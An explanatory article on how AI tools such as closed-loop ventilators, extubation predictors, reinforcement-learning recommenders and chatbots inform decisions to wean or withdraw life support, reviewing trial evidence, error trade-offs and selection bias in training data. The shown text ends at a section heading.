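# How an AI advisor should act when recommending the removal of life support

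## What counts as reversing life support, and what does an AI advisor do in it?

Life support is treatment, by machine or drug, that takes over the work of a failing organ. Clinicians call these treatments life-sustaining interventions, meaning that the patient would be likely to die soon without them. Most patients need them for days or weeks, so someone later has to decide when to stop each one. Software is now used in that decision in several ways. Some programs adjust the machine directly, others estimate how the patient will fare, and doctors and relatives ask chatbots their questions.

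Two invented patients are on ventilators. One is a woman with pneumonia whose lungs are clearing. She is awake, and her doctors think she may be able to breathe alone. The other is a man who is still in a coma after a cardiac arrest and has a poor prognosis. A clinician might take the breathing tube out of both of them. For the woman, this is liberation, which means removing support because the team thinks the patient can live without it. (Weaning is the gradual form, in which the machine does a little less each hour or day.) For the man, it is withdrawal, which means removing support because the team judges recovery unlikely or because the patient would not have wanted the treatment. Death usually follows withdrawal, and everyone involved expects it.

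Removing the tube takes nearly the same hand movements in both cases, but little else is alike. If the doctors have misjudged the woman, she will struggle for breath within hours or days and they can put the tube back, but if they have misjudged the man, he dies, because nobody plans to put his back. The bedside team can take the woman off the ventilator based on breathing tests, often by following a protocol. The man's case involves senior doctors and a family speaking for him, and sometimes an ethics committee or a court. Even knowing for certain whether he could breathe without the tube wouldn't help them decide, because some comatose patients can, and the doubt about him is whether he will ever wake, and in what state.

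### What the treatments do, and how long they leave for rescue

A ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Dialysis runs the blood through a filter that removes the waste, potassium and excess water that failing kidneys leave behind. A vasopressor is a drug, most often norepinephrine, that narrows the blood vessels to keep blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) draws blood out of the body through a large tube, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and pumps it back. One form supports only the lungs, while another also does much of the heart's pumping.

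These treatments differ greatly in rescue time, the time after removal in which staff can restore support before lasting harm. The figures are rough and depend on how much the patient's own organ can still do. A patient taken off vasopressors has only minutes. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay between changing a norepinephrine infusion and seeing the effect at three to five minutes, and that delay applies to restarting the drug as well as stopping it. A ventilated patient who makes no breathing effort also has only minutes before lack of oxygen injures the brain. One who breathes but slowly tires may have hours or days, which is why studies count extubation failure, the need to put the tube back, over windows that often run from 48 hours to seven days. A person with no kidney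 function usually lives for about a week after the last dialysis session, although a high potassium level can stop the heart sooner. A patient whose heart barely pumps has a few minutes at most once the ECMO tubes are out, and a surgical team needs longer than that to put them back, so clinicians normally turn the flow down and watch before removing the tubes.

The time in which a patient could still be rescued is useful only if someone is watching and the equipment is at hand. When life support is withdrawn, rescue is still physically possible for a time, but nobody intends to attempt it.

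### The kinds of AI advisor

The oldest kind is the closed-loop device, which measures the patient, changes a setting and repeats the process without waiting for a human. SmartCare/PS, a weaning system from the German manufacturer Dräger, tracks breathing rate, the size of each breath and exhaled carbon dioxide. It gradually reduces the ventilator's support and assesses whether the patient is ready to come off the ventilator, but a clinician still removes the breathing tube. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as having been in widespread clinical use for more than two decades.

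The evidence for such devices is better than for anything else in this field. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, pooled 62 randomised trials with 5,052 participants and found that automated systems probably shorten ventilation by about 24%. The need to put the tube back also fell by roughly a quarter, and deaths barely differed. A large trial published since, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), was less encouraging. It compared 602 patients on a fully automated mode with 599 on conventional ventilation. The median number of days alive and off the ventilator by day 28 was 16.7 in the automated group and 16.3 in the conventional group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups followed the same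 weaning protocol, so the trial mostly tested automatic control from the first hour of ventilation. Good protocols may also leave little for a machine to improve.

Automated vasopressor control is still largely experimental, and adjustment by hand remains the standard of care, as Felippe and colleagues note. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) identified six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients, most lasting two to four hours. Automatic control increased the share of time that blood pressure stayed in the target range by about 34 percentage points. Only one trial, with 39 septic shock patients, tested weaning patients off the drug.

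A risk score only turns a patient's measurements into a probability; it doesn't recommend a decision. Scores that estimate the risk of death, such as APACHE and SOFA, are widely used, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026). Machine-learning versions are at different stages of adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared part of a system that monitors patient records for sepsis, Medical Device Network reported in May 2026, but such alerts prompt staff to add treatment, not remove it. For removal, *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's earlier weaning predictor, once installed as a dashboard, cut the time patients spent with a breathing tube by about 21 hours. De Lazzaro and colleagues discuss the same predictor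 and consider the prospective evidence for shorter ventilation still limited. Chen and colleagues' newer model, which predicts whether removing the tube will succeed, is still a prototype and has yet to be tested prospectively.

Treatment recommenders go further and name an action. Most rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the sequence of actions that earns the highest total of some reward, such as survival. Because the program can't be allowed to experiment on patients, researchers train it on old hospital records. The best-known example, the AI Clinician, suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor in sepsis. Mortality was lower where doctors' doses happened to match its suggestions, but *Precision medicine in sepsis* points out that this association does not show that following the suggestions helps patients. Another recommender, for ventilator weaning, agreed with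 clinicians' decisions 85% of the time, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2025). That figure measures only how closely the program imitates clinicians. If those clinicians kept patients on ventilators too long, a program that agrees with them would do the same.

These systems remain almost entirely a research subject. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning. Only three had tested the result prospectively in people, and 45 relied on old records alone. The review also found a flaw that matters especially for removing life support. Researchers usually average irregular records into fixed blocks of time, typically four hours in sepsis work. In real insulin records, this averaging often made a doctor's response appear to come before the glucose reading that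 prompted it. In a simulation with 30 virtual diabetic patients, every recommender trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from, although the usual check against past records predicted a clear improvement. Insulin is not life support, but the timing mismatch would be worse for a drug like norepinephrine, which acts within five minutes.

The reward can also be badly chosen. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that rewarding shorter hospital stays can favour premature discharge. Rewarding fewer ventilator days could similarly favour early removal. Zhao's general rule is that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require.

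Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the newest advisors and the hardest to classify. Hospitals are exploring their use for documentation and for summarising information. De Lazzaro and colleagues observe that patients and caregivers also use them on their own, and warn that the models can fabricate answers, especially in settings where no one has validated them. For example, a daughter might ask a chatbot whether her father's ventilator should stay on, even though his hospital neither chose nor tested that chatbot.

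Nearly every tool in clinical use, then, serves liberation or general risk prediction, while the tools for withdrawal are mainly proposals. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might help when doctors and families disagree over whether treatment is still worth giving. The tools it discusses would supply parts of the answer, such as a survival estimate or a prediction of what an unconscious patient would have wanted, though the personalised version of that prediction is still hypothetical. The paper argues that doctors or courts should keep the final responsibility. Clinicians may be receptive to AI support. *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* (Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff interviewed at a university hospital were considerably open to using it when deciding whether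 to attempt resuscitation.

### Two errors and how to count them

An advisor can make two kinds of error about removing life support. Premature removal means withdrawing support from a patient who still needs it or would have recovered with it. Needless continuation means keeping a patient on support who no longer needs it, cannot benefit from it or would not want it. The table shows both errors for 100 hypothetical patients on ventilators, 80 of whom are ready to breathe on their own.

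| | Ready to breathe alone | Not ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommends "remove" | 64 | 4 (premature removal) | 68 |
| Advisor recommends "continue" | 16 (needless continuation) | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of ready patients for whom the advisor recommends removal, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unready patients for whom it recommends continuing, here 16 of 20, also 80%. A clinician at the bedside sees only the recommendation and does not know whether the patient is ready, so predictive value is what matters there. Advice to remove life support is right for 64 of 68 patients, a positive predictive value of 94%. Advice to continue is right for 16 of 32, a negative predictive value of 50%.

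Predictive values change with the proportion of patients who are ready. If only 20 of the 100 were ready, and sensitivity and specificity were still 80%, the advisor would recommend removal for 16 ready patients and 16 unready ones, so half of its removal recommendations would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues' extubation model has about the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (76%) as the invented advisor. Extubation succeeded in 92.7% of the patients, and the model's "remove" recommendations were right 97.7% of the time, five percentage points more. Its "continue" recommendations were right only 23.1% of the time. For the 1,561 patients in the test set, these rates imply about 27 premature removals and 289 needless continuations.

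Lowering the probability needed for a "remove" from 0.85 to 0.65 raises the negative predictive value to 72.5%, which the paper presents as an improvement. Errors of needless continuation do fall to about 19, but by the same arithmetic premature removals more than double, to about 64. The prototype's screen is looser still and labels anything from 50% upwards a high probability of success. All 5,202 patients in the data had also passed a spontaneous breathing trial (a short test of breathing with little or no help), and clinicians had gone on to remove their tubes. We therefore don't know how well the model would do on patients whose tubes doctors chose to leave in.

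The same table can describe withdrawal if "would not recover" replaces "ready to breathe alone". In liberation, staff notice most of the four premature removals and put the tube back. In withdrawal, those four patients would have recovered but are now dead, and their records look exactly like those of the 64 correct cases. This problem is known as the self-fulfilling prophecy. The columns are also less clearly defined, because whether survival with severe disability counts as recovery depends on what the patient would have accepted.

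None of these measures determines how much weight each error should get. On a related question, the standard position in medical ethics is the equivalence view, which holds that stopping a treatment and never starting it are morally equivalent if the patient's condition, prospects and wishes are the same. Whatever justifies not starting a ventilator, such as a refusal or the lack of any prospect of benefit, also justifies turning it off. Defenders also argue that doctors who feel unable to stop a treatment will hesitate to try it in doubtful cases. Philosophers still debate objections to the view, and many clinicians who accept it still find withdrawing treatment harder, because the death comes soon after something they did themselves. A designer who holds the equivalence view would give an AI advisor the same threshold for recommending "do not start" and "stop", but an advisor that learns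 from clinicians' past decisions would reproduce their reluctance to withdraw, and this would not be visible in its code.

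## What happens when a ventilator is removed too early or too late?

Researchers have measured the removal of ventilators better than that of any other form of life support. Intensive care staff take patients off ventilators every day, usually expecting them to live. If they misjudge the timing, they can generally put the tube back, so researchers can count the errors. These figures describe removal when the patient is expected to live, known as liberation, and help little with decisions about withdrawing a ventilator after a severe brain injury.

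### The steps of weaning

Weaning begins with a readiness screen, a short list of conditions that must hold before anyone tests the patient's own breathing. WEAN SAFE, a study of 5,869 ventilated patients in 481 intensive care units across 50 countries, used a typical list. The patient had to need less than 50% oxygen (room air is 21%) and only moderate pressure to hold the lungs open between breaths. They also had to be on little or no vasopressor and off paralysing drugs (Caldecott, Laffey and colleagues, 2026, *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation*).

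A patient who meets the conditions then has a spontaneous breathing trial. Staff either disconnect the ventilator and let the patient breathe through the open tube, or turn the support down very low, and then watch for 30 minutes to two hours. Typical criteria for passing are fewer than 35 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation above 90%, a rise of less than 20% in heart rate and blood pressure, and no sweating or distress. If the patient fails, someone is already at the bedside to restore support within seconds, and staff try again later.

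Passing shows that the patient can breathe, but the tube also keeps the airway open and lets staff suction out mucus. Before extubation (taking the tube out), staff check how strongly the patient coughs, how much mucus there is, and whether air leaks around the tube when they deflate the cuff that seals it. No leak suggests a swollen airway. Staff may also calculate the rapid shallow breathing index, which is breaths per minute divided by the size of each breath in litres. A patient taking 30 breaths a minute of 0.3 litres each scores 100, just under the usual limit of 105.

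*Liberation from mechanical ventilation using Extubation Advisor Decision Support (LEADS)* (Burns, Allan and colleagues, 2025) describes this index as the best current predictor, but reports a positive likelihood ratio of only 1.49. If 85% of patients succeed overall, a good score raises a patient's estimated chance of success to about 89%. The decision therefore rests mostly on judgement. In North America, respiratory therapists, who specialise in breathing support, usually run the trial, and a physician decides whether to remove the tube.

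Studies disagree about how long to observe a patient after removing the breathing tube. Burns and colleagues count a failure if the tube goes back within 48 hours, Wakhloo, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Reintubation in the ICU*, use 72 hours, and WEAN SAFE used seven days. A longer window counts more failures. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, followed patients at three University of Washington hospitals and found that 8% had failed within 12 hours, 20% within a week and 23% within two weeks. A mask that helps the patient breathe can also delay a failure until after a short window has ended.

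If the patient's breathing fails, staff sedate them and put the tube back, which is called reintubation. In *Extubation outcomes in critically ill post-craniotomy patients* (2025), a study of people recovering from surgery that opened the skull, the most common reason for reintubation was low blood oxygen that other treatment could not correct. The next most common reasons were respiratory distress, mucus the patient could not clear, and neurological decline.

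### When the tube comes out too early

Burns and colleagues put the failure rate for ventilator removal at 15–20% of critically ill patients, but the rate depends heavily on which patients a study includes. In Chaiken and colleagues' main group, who had all spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, removal failed within a week for 647 of 3,243 patients (20%). It failed for only 3.6% of another 3,685 patients who had spent less time on a ventilator, many of whom were probably routine cases after surgery.

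When a breathing tube is removed too early, staff usually catch the error and put it back. Of the 647 failures, 618 were reintubations and 29 were deaths. The researchers excluded patients with orders against resuscitation or reintubation. After the skull operations, 290 of 1,480 first extubations failed. A second attempt worked for 135 of those patients, and 142 of the 290 eventually came off the tube and left hospital alive. Many of the others received a tracheostomy, a breathing hole in the neck.

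Failed extubation is still expensive and often precedes death. Burns and colleagues cite an economic analysis in which patients whose extubation failed spent 21 days in intensive care, against 10 for those whose extubation succeeded, at about twice the hospital cost. Older cohort studies have generally found that between a quarter and a half of patients whose extubation fails die in hospital, against roughly 5–12% of those whose extubation succeeds. In the skull-surgery study, 71 (6%) of the 1,190 patients whose first extubation succeeded died in hospital. For comparison, Caldecott and colleagues report that among all patients who started weaning in WEAN SAFE, about 14% died in intensive care and 23% died before leaving hospital.

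Early removal does not cause all of the extra deaths among patients who fail, because these patients tend to be sicker to begin with. Some fail because of a new stroke or infection that would have happened with the tube still in place, and others would have failed whenever it came out. In WEAN SAFE, staff recorded a decision to limit treatment for 788 of the 4,523 patients who started weaning, about one in six, so some of the deaths probably followed a decision not to resume support.

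Part of the gap is probably due to the error itself. Putting a tube back into a patient who is already short of oxygen can cause a dangerous drop in oxygen or blood pressure, or a cardiac arrest, and the patient then faces more days on the ventilator. Nobody knows how large that part is, because no trial can assign patients to fail.

### When the tube stays in too long

Keeping a patient on a ventilator needlessly is harder to notice, because a patient who could have breathed alone looks much like one who could not. The delays in WEAN SAFE give some idea of how often this happens. The median patient waited one day between meeting the readiness conditions and the first attempt at breathing without the machine, but 1,013 patients, 22% of those who had an attempt, waited five days or more. By day 90, 65% of all patients in the study had come off the ventilator, and 28% had died on it.

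Some of this waiting was justified, because a patient can meet the conditions for oxygen and pressure while still unconscious, or before an operation that will require a ventilator anyway. Sedation is a more questionable reason to wait. In Caldecott and colleagues' data, about 31% of patients were deeply sedated on the first day they met the conditions, and a deeply sedated patient is unlikely to pass a breathing trial. In *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries*, the main report of the study, Pham, Heunks and colleagues (2023) name late starts and excessive sedation as two things hospitals might improve.

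Each extra day on the ventilator allows more time for pneumonia, delirium, airway injury and wasting of the breathing muscles, and the resulting weakness can last long after discharge. John Laffey, one of the study's leaders, said in a press release quoted by Healio (2023) that the risk of death rises substantially when weaning is prolonged. But slow weaning is also a sign of severe illness, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for early removal. *Using weak signals to predict spontaneous breathing trial success* (Lombardi, Jozwiak and colleagues, 2025) reported ventilator-associated pneumonia in 71% of patients who failed their first breathing trial and 20% of those who passed. The pneumonia may have caused the failures, or it may have resulted from longer ventilation.

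Accidents provide a more direct test. Patients sometimes pull out their own tubes, or the tubes slip out, before any doctor has judged the patient ready. If the patient then breathes well, the tube was no longer necessary. Studies in adults have usually found that about half manage without it, and more than half among those already being weaned from the ventilator, though many of these studies are small and old. *Neonatal Tracheal Intubation in the NICU*, a review of intensive care for newborns, gives reintubation rates of 58% after unplanned extubation and 12% after planned extubation, so 42% of the babies whose tubes came out by accident did not need them put back.

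That doesn't mean that 42% of all ventilated babies, or half of all ventilated adults, are ready for extubation. An adult who can grasp a tube and pull it out is more awake and stronger than most ventilated adults. Newborns' tubes more often come loose during movement or handling, so these babies are a less selected group, but their lungs and illnesses differ from those of adults. Still, the accidents show that waiting until nearly every extubation succeeds means keeping the tube in many patients who no longer need it. Outcome data alone can't settle how many patients should stay intubated unnecessarily to avoid one failed extubation, because that depends on how much weight each harm is given.

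### What automated weaning adds

A closed-loop ventilator can check all day, instead of once each morning, whether a patient is ready to be weaned. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* reports the ACTiVE trial, which tested the INTELLiVENT-ASV mode in seven Dutch and Swiss hospitals. According to *ACTiVE* (2026), a review on the critical-care site The Bottom Line, once the machine detects at least five spontaneous breaths in a row, it lowers its share of the breathing in steps and allows slightly more carbon dioxide, which encourages the patient to do more of the breathing. It restores the previous level of support if breathing becomes too shallow or stops, if oxygen falls or if the circulation becomes unstable.

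The machine can also run the breathing trial. It drops to minimal support for about 30 minutes and returns to the earlier setting at once if the patient struggles. Clinicians could use this feature or run the trial by hand, but either way the treating clinician decided whether to take out the tube. The automation therefore covers the steps of weaning that the machine can reverse by itself, but not removal of the tube, which a person would have to reverse.

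The two groups, 1,201 patients in all, had almost the same number of ventilator-free days (medians of 16.7 and 16.3) and similar rates of extubation failure. At 28 days, 37.2% of patients in the automated group and 36.5% in the conventional group had died. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes, which somewhat overstates the evidence. The results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher in the automated group, and the researchers designed the trial to find a benefit, not to rule out harm.

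A useful device may have shown no benefit partly because the comparison group had a good protocol, in which staff checked readiness at least three times a day. The mix of patients may also have contributed. About a quarter were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest and another quarter for neurological reasons, and a device that monitors breathing does little to help patients wake sooner. The trial also counted a death as zero ventilator-free days, so the result depended heavily on the original illness. A hospital with fewer staff might benefit more from the device, but this trial didn't include one.

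A smaller trial in children had a more encouraging result. Researchers at Children's Hospital Los Angeles randomly assigned 248 children with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, to usual care or to ventilation with a computer recommending changes to the settings. The trade magazine RT reported that weaning took a median of 0.09 days (about two hours) in the computer-guided group and 1.04 days in the usual-care group. The computer-guided group had stronger breathing muscles at the first breathing trial and functioned better when they left intensive care, but breathing strength was similar in the two groups by hospital discharge.

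The tool worked mainly by changing what happened before removal. It was designed to protect the lungs while leaving the child's own muscles enough work to stay strong. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *real time effort driven ventilator management*, shows that children in usual care also had a standardised breathing trial every day, so more frequent testing is unlikely to explain the difference. The trial needs repeating elsewhere because it took place at a single centre, between 2017 and 2024 (Medical Dialogues, *Pediatric ARDS Study Shows Early Weaning Benefit With Lung-Diaphragm Protective Ventilation*, 2025).

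### Tools that predict whether extubation will work

Other programs estimate the chance that extubation will fail, without adjusting the ventilator settings. Extubation Advisor, developed in Ottawa, measures how much the timing of a patient's breaths varies during the breathing trial. Healthy breathing is slightly irregular, and a patient under strain tends to breathe more regularly. The program monitors exhaled carbon dioxide, calculates a risk score from five measures of variation, and presents the score with a checklist and suggestions for lowering the risk. The therapist records a separate impression, and the doctor sees the whole report before deciding.

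Burns and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69 for the score in a study of 721 patients. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who fails than to one who succeeds, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rapid shallow breathing index scored 0.61 in the same study. Combining the new score with that index raised the AUC to 0.82, and combining it with clinicians' judgement raised it to 0.87, so the tool works better as an addition to what staff already know than as a replacement.

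LEADS, the trial of this tool, is at an early stage. Its pilot randomly assigned patients in ten Canadian intensive care units to have the report or not, mainly to find out whether hospitals could recruit enough patients. The pilot excluded people with severe brain injury, people who did not want the tube put back and people whom doctors expected to die, so it covered only liberation from the ventilator.

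The pilot has enrolled its 100 patients, and the team has applied for funding for a 700-patient trial, which would test whether patients do better, according to the University of Ottawa's *Turning ICU monitoring data into decision support for ventilation care*. Health Canada has approved the tool, it has the mark required for clinical use in the European Union, and the Ottawa Hospital is introducing it for a year. Andrew Seely, who co-leads the trial, also founded the company that makes the tool. Regulators have allowed clinical use before anyone has shown a benefit to patients, which is common for medical devices but is a reason to treat the score as advice.

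Chaiken and colleagues looked for information that most prediction models miss. Respiratory therapists write free-text notes about details that vital signs don't capture, such as a weak cough or thick mucus. The researchers used Llama-3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, to extract these details, then combined them with the usual measurements and medication doses in a simple statistical model. Llama's output closely matched the human labels for most features, though larger and newer language models might extract these details more accurately.

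Adding the notes raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.752, a gain well within the margin of error. In the test group, 81 patients whom staff had assessed with the hospital's own 19-question checklist went on to fail. The checklist had marked 40 of them as high risk, and the new model marked 59. That comparison is somewhat biased against the checklist, because staff gave extra care to the patients it marked and may have prevented some of the failures it correctly predicted, which can then look like false alarms in the records.

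The researchers also showed that the choice of patients can easily inflate a model's measured performance. When they included patients who had spent as little as an hour on a ventilator, the AUC rose to about 0.80. Short-stay patients are easy to recognise as low risk, and doctors seldom need help with them. AUCs from different hospitals therefore can't be compared without checking which patients each study included.

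### A comparison of a model, clinicians and chatbots

GITO, a system from a group led at the National University of Singapore, forecasts a patient's vital signs for the next six hours and uses the forecast to predict whether the patient will need the breathing tube put back in within that time. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on the old records of 205 Boston patients with heart failure or severe lung injury. They gave the same cases to clinicians, trainees and four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini-3 and Grok-4.1).

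GITO was right in 75.6% of cases, while medical students working alone were right in 58.7%. GPT-4o did best among the chatbots, at 67.2%. Gemini-3 was right in 60.0%, while GPT-5.1 (55.6%) and Grok-4.1 (56.6%) did slightly worse than the students. When shown GITO's prediction and explanation, the students were right in 73.4% of cases. They did slightly worse than the program alone because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

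The paper reports that 67 patients needed reintubation, but it also gives the proportion as 43%, which would be 89 patients, and the headline results fit 89. The correct count affects how the chatbots compare with simply predicting success for every patient. If 67 patients needed reintubation, that prediction would have been right in 67.3% of cases, as good as GPT-4o. If 89 did, it would have been right in 56.6%, level with Grok-4.1 and above GPT-5.1. The weights used in training match 67 failures among 205 patients, which suggests that the researchers may have trained their program on some of the same patients they used to test it.

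The chatbots also worked from fixed instructions that included standard weaning thresholds, and the researchers converted their probabilities into yes-or-no predictions using a 50% cutoff. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and GPT-4o was already an old one. The result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot can predict extubation failure from vital signs, but it doesn't measure what current models can do.

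Overall accuracy also doesn't show which error each advisor makes. In a second experiment, nine clinicians and trainees judged the cases with and without GITO. Without it, they were right only 59.5% of the time, but they recognised 82.4% of the patients who would fail, more than GITO did alone, because they predicted failure very often. The table separates the two errors and adds Chen and colleagues' extubation model for comparison. The ranges allow for both counts of failures in the GITO paper, and the clinicians' false alarms are calculated from their accuracy.

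| Who or what made the prediction | Missed, per 100 patients who failed | False alarms, per 100 patients who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' model | 24 | 20 |
| Chaiken and colleagues' model with notes | 27 | 34 |
| GITO alone | 22–28 | 22–28 |
| Nine clinicians and trainees alone | 18 | 52–58 |
| The same nine with GITO | 10 | 35–39 |

If staff followed the predictions, a missed failure would mean removing the ventilator too early, and a false alarm would mean continuing it needlessly. The rows can't be compared directly because the patients and the definitions of failure differ. The clinicians were notably cautious and would have kept the tube in more than half of the patients who did well without it. GITO's advice reduced both errors. It also cut the time for all 205 cases from 206 minutes to 53, or from about a minute per case to 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues believe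 that the explanations helped people correct their own mistakes, though 15 seconds leaves little time to check an explanation. Six of the nine also saw the cases unaided first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing them twice.

### The patients whom nobody extubated

Nearly all of these tools, like Chen and colleagues' model, were trained only on patients whose doctors decided to take the tube out. The records don't show what would have happened to the other patients if their tubes had been removed. A larger data set would not fix this selection problem.

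Suppose two patients have identical readings. The doctor hears one cough weakly and leaves the tube in, but extubates the other, who does well. A model trained on the records learns only from the success, so it will be too optimistic about a third patient with the same readings and a weak cough. It has estimated the chance of success given the readings *and* a doctor's decision to extubate, while the bedside team needs the chance given the readings alone. The two are equal only if the doctor's decision adds no information about how the patient will do.

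Decisions about extubation often depend on information missing from the records. Chaiken and colleagues' program found a mention of cough strength in the notes from the 12 hours before extubation for only 11% of patients, although staff routinely consider it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say which features cause failure without knowing what would have happened under different treatment. Zhang and colleagues state that GITO's forecasts assume the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Neither assumption is likely to hold for extubation, because doctors notice things they don't write down and there are patients whom nobody would extubate.

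The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If doctors were too cautious, many of the patients they left on the ventilator would have done well without it, but a model trained without those patients can't detect this. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model for real-time prediction*, Zappalà, Scaravilli and colleagues used records from 11,191 admissions to predict, hour by hour, whether a patient would come off the ventilator successfully within the next one to three days. Their 24-hour model had an AUC of 0.92 on patients from the Boston hospital where it was trained and 0.85 on patients from Amsterdam. Calculating from the paper's error rates, only about 27% of its positive signals in Amsterdam were followed by a successful removal within 24 hours.

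The other 73% look like false alarms, but some of those patients may have been ready for extubation while their doctors waited. The model's predictions are checked against what clinicians did, so clinicians' delays count as correct. Caldecott and colleagues cite an earlier finding that clinicians were more likely to delay extubation in women than in men, even after a successful breathing trial. A model trained on such records could predict later removal for women and score well for doing so.

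Predicting the result of a breathing trial instead of an extubation doesn't remove the selection problem, because doctors also choose which patients try breathing on their own. Lombardi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.92 for predicting the result of a first breathing trial in 232 patients, all of whom had been judged fit to try one. The study also excluded patients who had pulled out their own tube beforehand. That was reasonable for its purpose, but those patients are among the few who show what happens when the tube comes out without a doctor's decision.

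The newborn figures suggest how large the error could be. A model trained only on planned extubations would learn an average failure rate of 12%, while the rate among babies whose tubes came out unplanned was 58%. This matters most when an AI advisor recommends extubating a patient whom the doctors want to keep on the ventilator. Its training data come from patients whose doctors had decided to extubate and include few like this one, so its published accuracy does not apply.

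Randomised trials can solve part of this problem. If some patients' doctors see the advice and others' do not, comparing everyone in the two groups shows whether the advice helps, regardless of who is extubated. The 700-patient trial planned for Extubation Advisor could show this for that tool. It still wouldn't show how patients left on the ventilator would have breathed without it, unless the advice persuaded some doctors to extubate earlier.

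## When is it safe to stop dialysis, and what follows when it is stopped?

Researchers can come closer to a randomized test of stopping dialysis than of removing breathing tubes, because a stable patient under observation can usually miss a dialysis session and make it up the next day. The best evidence on stopping dialysis comes from one trial of this kind, but it covers only patients whose kidneys may recover.

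Those patients have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often after an infection, major surgery or a period of low blood pressure. Their kidneys may recover within days or months, and stopping dialysis is then a form of liberation. In chronic kidney failure, long-standing disease has permanently destroyed most of the kidneys' function. These patients need dialysis for life unless they receive a transplant, so stopping it is withdrawal, and death usually follows within days or weeks.

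The 2012 guideline from KDIGO, an international kidney-disease group, recommends stopping dialysis when the kidneys have recovered enough to meet the patient's needs, or when dialysis no longer fits the goals of care. *Dialyze Less, Recover More?* (2025), from the online journal club NephJC, points out that the guideline offers no strategy for weaning patients with acute kidney injury off dialysis.

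### The LIBERATE-D trial

Many US hospitals give stable patients with acute kidney injury dialysis three times a week, the schedule used for chronic kidney failure, until they show clear signs of recovery. *A Conservative Dialysis Strategy and Kidney Function Recovery* (Liu, Siew and Tuot, 2025) tested this practice in 220 adults at four US centres, who had started dialysis a median of nine days earlier. All had to be stable, so patients on a ventilator or a continuous vasopressor were excluded.

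Half the patients had three dialysis sessions a week until their urine output or creatinine clearance reached a set level. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle. Its clearance is the volume of blood the kidneys clear of it each minute, about 100 millilitres in a healthy adult. Doctors tried stopping dialysis when clearance rose above 20 millilitres a minute, or when the patient produced more than a litre of urine a day (two litres with diuretics, drugs that increase urine) and blood creatinine was falling by itself.

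The other half had dialysis only when they met one of the criteria listed in The Bottom Line's *LIBERATE-D*: a urea nitrogen level above 112 mg/dL (urea is another waste product), potassium above 6, severely acidic blood, or a need for more than five litres of oxygen a minute because of excess fluid. Doctors could also order a session on their own judgement.

| | Dialysis only when criteria met | Three sessions a week |
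|---|---|---|
| Recovered by hospital discharge | 70 of 109 (64%) | 55 of 109 (50%) |
| Had any dialysis after joining the trial | 65.5% | 91.8% |
| Sessions per week (median) | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Dialysis-free days by day 28 (median) | 21 | 5 |
| Episodes of low blood pressure linked to dialysis | 69 | 97 |
| Deaths in hospital | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Deaths by day 28 | 14 | 7 |
| Deaths by day 90 | 14.7% | 18.5% |

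Recovery meant being alive and going at least 14 days in a row without dialysis. About a third of the criteria group never had another session, compared with 8% of the scheduled group. Since patients were assigned to the groups at random, roughly a quarter of the scheduled patients probably had further dialysis that they would have avoided entirely under the criteria.

By day 28, twice as many patients had died in the criteria group as in the scheduled group. This is a reason for caution, although a difference of seven deaths could easily be due to chance, and by day 90 the scheduled group had the higher death rate. The trial was too small to show which strategy leads to fewer deaths. Serious adverse events were uncommon and mostly unrelated to the dialysis strategy. The criteria group had fewer episodes of low blood pressure, but it also had about 40% fewer sessions, so each session was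 probably no less likely to cause one.

The faster recovery partly reflects how the trial counted it. A patient on the fixed schedule could not count as recovered until doctors stopped the sessions, even if the kidneys had been working for a week. Edward Siew, one of the investigators, said in a Vanderbilt Health news release that the fixed schedule may mask signs of recovery or even slow it. The trial can't separate those two explanations. The two groups' recovery rates had converged by days 28 and 90, so there is stronger evidence that patients got off dialysis sooner than that kidneys were saved that would otherwise have failed.

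### Why the adjusted result is weaker

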